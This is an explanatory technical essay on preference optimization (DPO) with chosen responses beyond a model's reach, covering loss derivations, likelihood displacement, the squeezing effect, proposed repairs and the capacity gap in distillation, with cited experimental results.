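# Does preferring responses a model cannot produce help or harm alignment training?

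## When a preferred response is out of the model's reach

Alignment training shapes how a language model behaves towards the people who use it. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then drifts into an executive order, a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties.

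Much alignment training shows the model better answers than its own. A much stronger model often writes these answers, because its answers are cheap and usually good. The model in training learns to prefer responses it would have been unlikely to produce itself. Experiments partly conflict on whether this teaches it the substance of those responses or only their style.

### Policies and preference pairs

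For any prompt, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Picking tokens one after another produces a response, and multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, which researchers call the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change a model's behavior. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to make each token of those responses more probable. Preference pairs add examples of what to avoid, which SFT data lacks. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

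Suppose the prompt is "Does water boil at a lower temperature on top of Mont Blanc than at sea level, and by how much?" The chosen response is "Yes, by about 16 °C. The summit is roughly 4,800 metres high, and the boiling point falls by about 1 °C for every 300 metres. Water there boils at about 84 °C." The rejected response is "Yes! The air is thinner on a mountain, so water boils sooner. On Mont Blanc the difference would be a few degrees." As Lambert points out, a chosen response need only be better than its alternative, so an answer of 12 °C could also have been chosen over "a few degrees".

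Developers commonly train on such pairs in one of two ways. In the older method, they first train a separate reward model on the pairs to score any response. The policy then generates its own responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model or sampling. It widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, measured relative to a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting policy.

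DPO accepts preference pairs from any source, so the preferred response may be one the model can't produce. This can't happen in reinforcement learning when the policy learns from responses it has just produced.

### Wording, facts and reasoning

A response is out of reach when the policy would almost never sample it. The chosen answer about Mont Blanc could be out of reach for quite different reasons.

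A preferred response may be out of reach because its wording is unlike the policy's. A model that usually opens with a compliment, explains air pressure at length and closes with an offer of further help will almost never write those three clipped sentences, even if it has learned everything in them. Or the policy may lack the facts, such as the height of Mont Blanc or the rule about 300 metres. Or it may have both facts but fail at the reasoning, because it cannot reliably divide one number by the other and subtract the result from 100.

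Training has to change something different in each of these cases. New phrasing requires a change of habit. A missing fact is harder to teach, because one pair can supply at most the facts it contains, and a policy that lacks the heights of other mountains may learn to quote heights anyway. When the reasoning is missing, making the digits "84" more probable after this one prompt does not teach the model the division that produced them.

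### Measuring reach

The probability that the policy gives to a whole response doesn't show whether the response is within its reach, because any particular long response is improbable. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.8, the text is ordinary for that policy, yet the probability of the whole response is 0.8 to the power of 200, or about 4 in 10^20. A 20-token response with a probability of 0.2 per token is about 250,000 times as probable, even though each of its tokens is unlikely under the policy.

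Dividing a response's log-probability by its number of tokens removes the effect of length. The closer this average log-probability per token is to zero, the more familiar the response is to the model.

| Response (invented figures) | Probability of the whole | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens at 0.8: ordinary text | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ | −0.22 |
| 20 tokens at 0.2: foreign wording | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −1.61 |
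| 199 tokens at 0.8, one at 0.0001: a single unknown fact | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ | −0.27 |

*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a complete open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses the same division by length in its DPO loss to counter judges' preference for long answers. As a measure of reach, the average is good at detecting wording unfamiliar to the policy, especially when compared with the average for the policy's own responses, but poor at detecting facts the policy lacks. In the last row of the table, the policy assigns little probability to the one token that matters, and the average hardly changes.

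For facts and reasoning, it is better to ignore the given response and test whether the policy can reach the same result in its own words. One can sample, say, 100 answers to the Mont Blanc prompt and count how many are close to 84 °C. If 60 are, then at most the wording of the chosen response was out of the policy's reach. If none are, the true success rate is probably below 3%. Adding the height and the 300-metre rule to the prompt and sampling again then helps to show whether the policy lacked the facts, in which case it should now succeed, or lacks the reasoning, in which case it should still fail. This test requires a way to check answers, which is easy in arithmetic and hard for advice or essays.

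The third measure is the gap in benchmark scores between the model that wrote the response and the policy. It is the crudest of the measures and the most often available. The size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark. When the *Tulu 3* team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same SFT data, the larger led by 15 points on GSM8K, which tests grade-school arithmetic (91.1 against 76.2), and by 22 on MATH, which is harder (53.7 against 31.5). The gap compares the models only on average, so the smaller model could still have written many of the larger model's answers.

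### Where the responses come from

Data is on-policy if the current policy sampled it. All other data is off-policy, including human-written text and responses that the same model wrote many updates ago. Off-model is a narrower term for data that a different model wrote, following the definition of off-model SFT in the LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* A response can be off-policy or off-model and still be within the policy's reach. For example, a weaker model's answer is off-model, but the policy might easily have given it.

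The literature uses "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term for responses from the current family of models, whereas in reinforcement learning it means only samples from the latest version. In *Tulu 3*, an "on-policy" pair has one response from the model about to be trained with DPO and one from a different model.

The simplest way to build off-model pairs is to label each response by which model wrote it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *daDPO*, describe the usual form, with a strong model as teacher and the policy as student. The student first trains with SFT on the teacher's answers. Then DPO treats the teacher's answer to each prompt as chosen and the student's own answer as rejected. Nobody compares the two answers, on the assumption that the teacher is an optimal policy. *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*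 (2023) reports an early trial on Orca 13B, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 chosen over answers from its older InstructGPT. Orca improved significantly more from DPO on these pairs than from further SFT on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts.

Intel's public dataset orca_dpo_pairs follows the same pattern. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the approach common and describes the dataset as GPT-4 answers chosen over those of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-13B. The stronger model's answer is not always the better one. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, had GPT-4 Turbo rejudge all 12,859 pairs for its tutorial *Clean a Preference Dataset with JudgeLMTask and GPT4-turbo*. The judge reversed about 2,000 of the labels and called another 4,000 pairs a tie, so it confirmed only a little over half of the labels, even though GPT-4 models are known to favour text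 resembling their own, which should have helped the chosen answers. Argilla also reports that a model trained on a filtered set of 5,922 pairs did better than one trained on them all. This is a vendor's account of its own tool, and the filter removed low-scoring answers as well as wrong labels.

A more careful recipe has a judge pick the preferred response for each prompt. The *Tulu 3* team drew four models at random from a pool for each prompt and had each write a response. GPT-4o then rated the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean became the chosen one, and a random response with a lower mean became the rejected one. The pool of 22 outside models ranged from InternLM2.5 1.8B to Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o itself. A small model's response can be chosen, but large models' responses presumably are chosen more often,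 so many of the chosen responses for an 8-billion-parameter student will come from models several times its size. The team used prompts from SFT to build 96,911 pairs entirely from other models' responses and 19,444 pairs with one response from the student. Adding the pairs with a student response gave a better average score than using only other models' responses, which is early evidence that the distance between data and policy matters.

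### Two expectations

One view is that preferring responses beyond the model's reach is not a problem, because better examples give better models. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) offers the most direct support. Its experiments lowered the quality of the rejected response while keeping the chosen one at the highest quality, then raised the quality of the chosen response while keeping the rejected one at the lowest. The quality of the chosen response had the most effect on the results. *Tulu 3* also supports this view. The team's own mix of pairs beat UltraFeedback, an older public dataset, by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B. The team hypothesizes that the 70B had less to learn from UltraFeedback because weaker models wrote most of it. But both results are weak evidence about reach, because they concern the quality of the chosen responses, and neither team measured how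 far those responses were from what the policy could write.

Zhang and colleagues tested the teacher-over-student recipe by removing 20% of the parameters of Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and using the intact model as teacher. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compared each answer with that of an older OpenAI model, the pruned student won 27% of comparisons before training, 44% after SFT on the teacher's answers and 51% after DPO. The teacher won 66%. A student that had lost half its parameters improved only from 0.5% to 12%. These are real gains, but a model can win more of a judge's comparisons by changing its style.

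The opposite expectation is that a model shown responses beyond its ability will copy only their surface style. The classic evidence is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), which examined open models after SFT on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters liked the models' fluent, confident and well-structured answers, and more imitation data brought the style closer to ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the accuracy of the broadly trained imitators stayed level or fell. The same models did become significantly less toxic, which complicates the lesson for alignment, because manner is sometimes what developers want to teach.

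Lambert rejects the idea that training after pretraining changes only style, citing pretrained models that learned to produce long chains of reasoning and then scored higher on a range of reasoning tests. Those models learned from their own attempts at mathematics problems, through reinforcement learning. The example therefore shows that later training can change substance, but it doesn't show whether training on responses from another source can do so. Applying the evidence on imitation to DPO also requires further argument, because DPO learns from the contrast between a preferred and a rejected response, while SFT has no rejected response.

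If better examples give better models, the policy's success rate on new problems should rise with the quality of the chosen responses, even when the policy could not have written them. If the policy only copies surface features, its answers should become more like the stronger model's in length, format and tone, and may well please a judge, but its success rate should stay the same or fall.

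## What the preference loss does with an improbable response

DPO's loss depends on ratios of probabilities, so making an improbable preferred response a hundred times as probable can lower the loss considerably even though the policy still almost never writes it. In some runs, the preferred response even becomes less probable. The loss formula explains part of this, and the way a network shares its parameters across responses explains the rest.

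### The loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning with a reward model: find the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best policy under this goal multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and then rescales, so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

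reward(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, π(y|x) is the policy's probability for y given x, and π₀(y|x) is the reference model's. The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice.

Rafailov and colleagues then used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one option beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels. Writing c for the chosen response and r for the rejected one, the margin m and the loss L for a pair are

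m = β log [π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] − β log [π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)]

L = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Training minimizes the average of L over all pairs. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so m is 0, σ(m) is one half and the loss is 0.69. The constant β sets how far the log-probabilities must move to produce a given margin. At β = 0.1, a common value, the gap between the two log-probabilities must change by ten to change the margin by one.

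The gradient, which gives the direction of each update, is

∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇ log π(c|x) − ∇ log π(r|x)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the network's parameters that increases a quantity fastest. Training moves against ∇L, so every update pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down, with equal coefficients. The factor σ(−m) weights the pair. It starts at one half, drops to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and is below 0.01 at a margin of 5. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

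### The same loss from different outcomes

The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses and β is 1. The chosen response starts at a probability of 0.01, the rejected one at 0.60 and a third, which appears in no pair, at 0.39. If they end at 0.005, 0.05 and 0.945, the chosen response's probability has halved and the rejected one's has fallen to a twelfth of its starting value. The margin is then log(0.5) − log(1/12) = log 6, or about 1.79, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.15.

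| Outcome (invented figures) | Chosen | Rejected | Third response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Chosen halves, rejected collapses | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.945 | 0.15 |
| Chosen rises sixfold, rejected stays | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Each response has its own separate score | 0.037 | 0.371 | 0.591 | 0.15 |

The three outcomes have the same loss because Z(x), the only term that involved responses outside the pair, has cancelled. In one outcome, though, the third response has almost all the probability. If that response is poor, the policy has become worse even though its loss has fallen.

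In a long response, small changes in token probability produce a large change in the probability of the response. For the 200-token response in the previous section, raising the average token probability from 0.80 to 0.82 makes the response about 140 times as probable. At β = 1, with the rejected response unchanged, this gives a margin of 4.9 and reduces the pair's weight to 0.007. At β = 0.1, the same change leaves a weight of 0.38, so the pair keeps influencing training for much longer.

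### Likelihood displacement

In early 2024, several groups noticed that chosen responses often become less probable during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When it occurs, the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

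Researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the many tokens in a response, or the SFT stage before DPO. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained three small open models on one prompt at a time, with a single token as each response. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. Displacement occurred in every setting. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". The results were similar without prior SFT.

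All these chosen tokens were probable at the start, so displacement can happen even when the chosen response is within the model's reach. Razin and colleagues trace it to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses. A language model represents the text so far as a vector and each possible next token as another vector. It scores each token by the inner product of the two, which is larger the more closely they point the same way. An update against "Never" turns the text vector away from the vector for "Never", which also lowers the score of "No" if its vector points in a similar direction. The tokens whose scores rise are those aligned with the chosen vector minus the rejected one. Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction can favour "Yes".

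The last row of the table above is consistent with this account. If every response had a separate score with no shared parameters, an update on a single pair would always make the chosen response more probable. The chosen response's probability could halve in the table only because lowering the rejected response's probability lowered it too.

For longer responses, the team derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let C be the sum of the model's text vectors at each step through the chosen response, and R the same sum for the rejected one. The score is ⟨C, R⟩ − ‖C‖², the inner product of C and R minus the squared length of C. The team trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, selected so that the groups ranged from low to high scores. The probability of the chosen responses rose in the low-scoring groups and fell further as the group's score increased.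 The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict the effect.

In the most practical test, the team sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from the model itself and marked refusals as better than compliance, with a reward model breaking ties. Because the models were already fairly safe, over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the training was meant only to teach refusal. DPO on pairs written by other models and labelled by humans made the chosen responses more probable, so no displacement occurred.

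In this experiment, the self-sampled pairs caused harm, probably because the two responses in each pair were so alike, while pairs from other models caused none. This counts against any simple rule that on-policy data is safer. But the experiment didn't vary how far the other models' refusals were from what Llama could write, so it doesn't show that chosen responses should be as distant as possible.

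### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied the same puzzle for rejected responses by tracking how a single update on one response changes the probability of every other. To first order, the change in log-probability is −ηAKG, where η is the step size and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's scores for the training response. K measures how strongly the two responses share parameters, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. When K is large, training on one response also affects the other.

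They found that pushing down an already improbable response shifts probability toward the most probable one, which they call the squeezing effect. Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. A step of size η against a response with probability p lowers its score by η(1 − p) and raises every other response's score by η times that response's probability, so the most probable response's score rises the most. The following invented example has four responses and η = 1.

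| Response pushed down | 0.70 becomes | 0.20 becomes | 0.09 becomes | 0.01 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most probable (0.70) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| The least probable (0.01) | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

Pushing down the most probable response spreads its probability over the alternatives. Pushing down the least probable one frees less than 0.01, yet the most probable response gains 0.10, almost all of it from two responses that the update did not target. Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected response must lose probability and that the most probable of the others must gain it. They also observed that the rest usually lose probability, and lose more the rarer the rejected response was, but this is not guaranteed.

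Full DPO also raises the chosen response, which offsets the lift that lowering the rejected response gives to other scores. If both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, the two effects on other scores cancel exactly. Once two longer responses diverge, their later tokens follow different texts, so the effects no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland found that in off-policy DPO the probability of every response they tracked fell, including rewordings of the chosen one. They suggest that the freed probability goes to whatever was already most likely, which may explain why DPO models sometimes repeat phrases.

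The main hazard here is therefore an improbable rejected response, rather than a chosen response the model cannot produce. The teacher-over-student recipe avoids this at first, because the student wrote the rejected response. Pairs built entirely from other models' answers, which made up most of the *Tulu 3* mix, are more exposed to it.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, reproduced the pattern in a small network with four prompts and ten responses. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first, then fell, and probability moved to two responses that appeared in no preference pair. The problem was mildest when the chosen and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.12, to imitate on-policy data, rather than 0.02.

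Their explanation needs a qualification for improbable chosen responses. They show that the loss is π(c)/π(r) times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability, π(r), as to the chosen one's, π(c), and conclude that training comes to concentrate on lowering π(r). If π(c) is 0.01 and π(r) is 0.60, that ratio is one sixtieth, so the loss is at first far more sensitive to the chosen probability. The ratio also describes sensitivity to the probabilities, whereas training changes the model's parameters. In the gradient with respect to those parameters, the two log-probability terms have coefficients of equal size.

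Later work has mostly refined these accounts. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses so clearly worse that their loss is small but their gradient still disturbs the model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon and attributes it to directions in which the loss curves sharply. Keeping the two terms separate is useful because displacement is the fall in the chosen response's probability, while squeezing is one account of where probability goes.

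Razin and colleagues observed chosen responses becoming more likely, so a fall in their probability is not inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that it is, because the expected log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference model equals minus a KL divergence, which can't be positive. But this identity averages over responses drawn from the reference model, so it doesn't apply to chosen responses from another model. Lambert writes that the exact impact of displacement in practice is not well known, though it may help explain why online methods can outperform ordinary DPO.

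### Where the loss leads in theory

*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, whose experiments favoured high-quality chosen responses, also derives the policy that would minimize the loss. Write π₊ for the distribution from which the chosen responses come and π₋ for that of the rejected ones. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ [π₊(y|x) / π₋(y|x)]^(1/β) × π₀(y|x)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". A response gains if it appears more often on the chosen side than on the rejected side. The result assumes unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution. It also assumes that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws. The teacher-over-student recipe satisfies that last assumption, since each model writes its answer separately. Pairs in which a judge picks the better of two answers do not, because whether an answer becomes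 the chosen one depends on its rival.

If the student is the reference model and writes the rejected responses, then at β = 1 the optimum is π₊, the teacher's distribution. A smaller β exaggerates the differences between teacher and student. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 1% of the time, while the student gives A 10% of the time and B 0.01%. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so A's weight is 2¹⁰ × 0.1, or about 100, and B's is 100¹⁰ × 0.0001, or 10¹⁶. The optimal policy would almost always give B, although the teacher gives A twenty times as often. Real training stops long before this point, but the formula still favors whatever most distinguishes the teacher from the student, which may be phrasing as easily as accuracy.

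Another theorem covers training where the chosen responses stay fixed while the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones. Because probabilities sum to one, the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own samples is zero. If all pairs had the same weight, the rejected responses would contribute nothing on average, and DPO would be SFT on the chosen responses. For small β the weights stay near one half, and DPO amounts to SFT plus a mild pull towards the reference model. The proof approximates σ by a straight line, so it needs β times the log-ratios to be small. It also needs the chosen and rejected responses to be independent. Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset departs from these conditions as the policy moves away from the model that wrote the rejected responses.

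The experimental results closely match the theorem. Both methods started from the *Tulu 3* team's 8B SFT model. With prompts from the Open Assistant 2 dataset, DPO with refreshed rejected responses scored 19.0 on AlpacaEval, and SFT on the same chosen responses scored 18.7. With UltraFeedback prompts, the scores were 37.6 and 35.8. Scores on four other benchmarks differed by less than a point. DPO was still ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, so the rejected responses may help a little. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) supports this reading. It measured the two terms of DPO separately and found that the chosen term mainly drives training, as in supervised learning, while the rejected term later affects behaviour outside the training distribution and may help DPO generalize better than SFT.

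The evidence on imitating ChatGPT therefore applies fairly directly to this kind of DPO training. If SFT on a teacher's answers teaches mostly style, switching to DPO with the policy's own latest answers as the rejected responses probably won't change much.

### Responses that appear in no pair

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also argues that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. The proof assumes that gradient descent can adjust each response's log-ratio independently. It cannot, even without shared parameters, because probabilities must sum to one, so the probability of an absent response can change. In the last row of the first table, for example, the third response's probability rises from 0.39 to 0.59 although its score does not change.

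The claim fails more plainly in a real network. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose sharply, even though "Yes" appeared in no pair. The two unseen responses in Yan and colleagues' network also became more likely. The weaker point, that DPO does not directly push the model towards a good response missing from the data, still holds.

This sharing is the only reason an out-of-reach answer could help. Making the clipped answer about Mont Blanc more probable may also raise the probability of a wordier answer that gives 84 °C and that the policy might actually write. It may also raise the probability of clipped answers with the wrong figure. The loss doesn't determine which happens; that depends on which responses the network treats as similar.

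### When style changes faster than substance

An invented example shows how a pair's weight can fall to nearly zero before the policy learns to prefer the correct result. Suppose the policy chooses a style (clipped or chatty) and a result (correct or incorrect) independently. The chosen response is clipped and correct, and the rejected one is chatty and incorrect. With β = 1, the margin is the gain in the log-odds of the clipped style plus the gain in the log-odds of the correct result. Suppose also that the style changes ten times as fast as the result under the same gradient.

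When the margin reaches 5, style has contributed 4.55 of it and substance 0.45. The odds of the clipped style have risen about 94-fold, and those of a correct result only about 1.6-fold. If the policy started with a 10% chance of a correct result, it now has about a 15% chance. The pair's weight has fallen to 0.007, so further training on it has little effect.

If both responses are clipped, they differ only in the result, so the whole margin has to come from that difference. The same margin of 5 then raises the odds of a correct result about 148-fold. Reaching that margin takes eleven times as much training as before, but even with equal training the odds would rise about 12-fold.

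The example depends on β and on the assumed difference in speed, which the classifier experiments on safety data discussed later help to assess. At β = 0.1, a margin of 5 requires a total change of 50 in the log-odds, and by then the odds of a correct result would also have risen 94-fold. A small β therefore postpones the problem, provided training lasts long enough. The example also assumes that the policy can produce correct results by some general method. If it lacks the reasoning to do so, training might raise the odds of a correct result only for this prompt.

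### Repairs and their limits

The oldest remedy is to run SFT before DPO. When the preference pairs come from another source, Rafailov and colleagues advise first training the reference model on the chosen responses. This makes those responses more probable, but Ren and Sutherland found that the longer SFT lasts, the more probabilities fall during DPO. They propose including the rejected responses in the SFT stage as well, so that DPO no longer pushes down a response that is already improbable. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the analysis to on-policy reinforcement learning, with a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

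Another common repair adds an SFT term, −α log π(c|x), to the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that this term can dominate. The gradient weight on the chosen response's log-probability becomes βσ(−m) + α. With the usual β = 0.1 and α = 1, the SFT part is twenty times the DPO part at the start of training, and the ratio grows with the margin. In the paper's training runs on a small Qwen model, this loss drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the policy far from its reference. A much smaller α leaves the original problem in place. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the added term prevented the collapse, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more.

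DPO-Positive instead subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less probable than it was under the reference model. This rules out the halving in the first example, but the loss still falls, to 0.08, if the chosen response stays at 0.01, the rejected one drops to 0.05 and the third rises to 0.94. The penalty does little for a response out of the model's reach, because it only keeps the probability from dropping below a starting value that was already close to zero.

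Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with an average of the policy's and the reference model's. This limits how much suppressing the rejected response can lower the loss. With equal weights in the average, the halving in the first example would raise the loss from 0.69 to 0.73. The method's guarantee is again relative to the starting probability. The chosen response keeps at least half of that probability if the loss falls at every step.

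| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

These are Cho and colleagues' scores for following instructions (IFEval) and for arithmetic (GSM8K). Bounded-DPO scores highest throughout, but they ran each configuration only once and the gaps are at most about three points. Ordinary DPO scores only slightly lower, although it is the one loss in their training curves under which the chosen responses became less probable. Lambert lists other variants, including Cal-DPO and AlphaPO, and judges the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

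## Distillation: when a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's output, is older than preference tuning. Researchers have known since 2019 that the strongest teacher does not always produce the best student. This problem, called the capacity gap, is the longest-studied case of training data that is too advanced for the model learning from it.

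### Soft labels and generated text

An image classifier gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a teacher scores a photograph of a husky 10 for "dog", 6 for "wolf" and 2 for "cat". The probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. The correct label is "dog", but the teacher's probabilities, called soft labels, also show that the animal looks more like a wolf than a cat. To make this information easier to learn from, developers divide the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%.

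The student's loss combines the true label with the soft one:

L = (1 − λ) × (cross-entropy with the true label) + λτ² × (KL divergence between teacher and student)

Here τ is the temperature and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The factor τ² offsets the smaller gradients that softening produces.

For a language model the categories are tokens, so the teacher can supply a soft label at every position in a text. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities and normally a token vocabulary shared with the student. Developers often have neither, so they let the teacher write responses and train the student on them with SFT. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and another 30%, a soft label records both probabilities, but a written response contains only one of the words. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) therefore caution in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought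 Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that findings about soft labels do not carry over to generated text without new tests. The same caution applies to preference pairs, which also consist of generated text, because the capacity gap was first found with soft labels.

### The trade-off in image classifiers

In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) trained a small image classifier with two convolutional layers, using teachers with four to ten layers. Larger teachers were more accurate, but as teacher size increased, the student's accuracy rose and then fell. The researchers attribute this to three effects of enlarging the teacher. Its predictions improve, which helps the student, but its behavior becomes harder for the student to reproduce, and its probabilities concentrate on one answer, so the soft labels carry less information.

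Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Their student and teachers had the same depth but different widths.

| Teacher's width relative to the student | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | 8.75% |
| 1× | 8.75% | 8.18% |
| 2× | 6.27% | 7.61% |
| 3× | 5.34% | 7.68% |
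| 4× | 4.96% | 7.73% |
| 8× | 4.41% | 8.03% |

The widest teacher made about half as many errors as a student trained without a teacher, but it produced a worse student than a teacher a quarter as wide. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, every teacher raised the student's error. A teacher with an error of 23.9% raised it from 30.2% to 31.0%. Stopping distillation partway and finishing on the true labels lowered the student's error to between 29.0% and 29.5%, but smaller teachers still produced slightly better students.

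Cho and Hariharan raised the temperature to 20 to test whether overconfident soft labels caused this pattern. The pattern remained, so they concluded that the student lacked the capacity to imitate a large teacher. On CIFAR-10 test images, the student disagreed with the 3× teacher 6.3% of the time and with the 8× teacher 7.0% of the time. On the training images, it disagreed with each teacher only 1.7% of the time. The student could match the large teacher's answers on images it had trained on but was worse at matching them on new images. A language model might likewise learn to reproduce a teacher's solutions without learning the method behind them.

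Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, offer another explanation. They found that larger teachers distinguish less between the wrong categories, so for a photo of a dog, "wolf" and "cat" get about the same low probability. Increasing those differences made large teachers more useful. If they are right, part of the gap comes from the form of the soft labels rather than from the student's limits, and that part should not arise when the student learns from generated text.

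### Teacher assistants

Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed bridging the size gap between teacher and student with an intermediate network, which they called a teacher assistant. The large teacher trains the assistant, and then the assistant alone trains the student.

| Student, assistant and teacher (layers or blocks) | No teacher | Teacher only | With assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, CIFAR-10 (2, 4, 10) | 70.2 | 72.6 | 73.5 |
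| Plain network, CIFAR-100 (2, 4, 10) | 41.1 | 44.6 | 44.9 |
| ResNet, ImageNet (14, 20, 50) | 65.2 | 66.6 | 67.4 |

The assistant improved accuracy in every case, but by less than a percentage point. Each figure is the best test accuracy from 120 trials with different training settings, so such small gains call for caution. The best assistant was usually the one whose accuracy, rather than size, was about midway between the student's and the teacher's.

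Cho and Hariharan tried the same approach and saw no benefit. When they used the 8× teacher to train a 3× network, which then taught the student, the student's error was 7.99%, against 8.03% without the intermediate step. With a 3× teacher trained only on the true labels, the error fell to 7.68%. Both they and Mirzadeh and colleagues found that a mid-sized teacher can beat the largest one, but Mirzadeh and colleagues found that assistants taught by the large network were better than assistants trained from scratch.

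### Scaling laws for language models

In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a rule for choosing the best teacher without a search. They pruned GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters to various sizes and distilled each original into its pruned copies with soft labels. The best teacher was consistently about 2.5 times the size of the student. By this rule, an 8-billion-parameter student should learn from a 20-billion-parameter teacher, and a 400-billion-parameter teacher would be far too large. In a larger test, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 22.5 on the reading benchmark DROP when distilled from LLaMA2-7B and 18.9 when distilled from LLaMA2-13B. But the students were always pruned from their own teachers, whereas teacher and student are usually trained separately.

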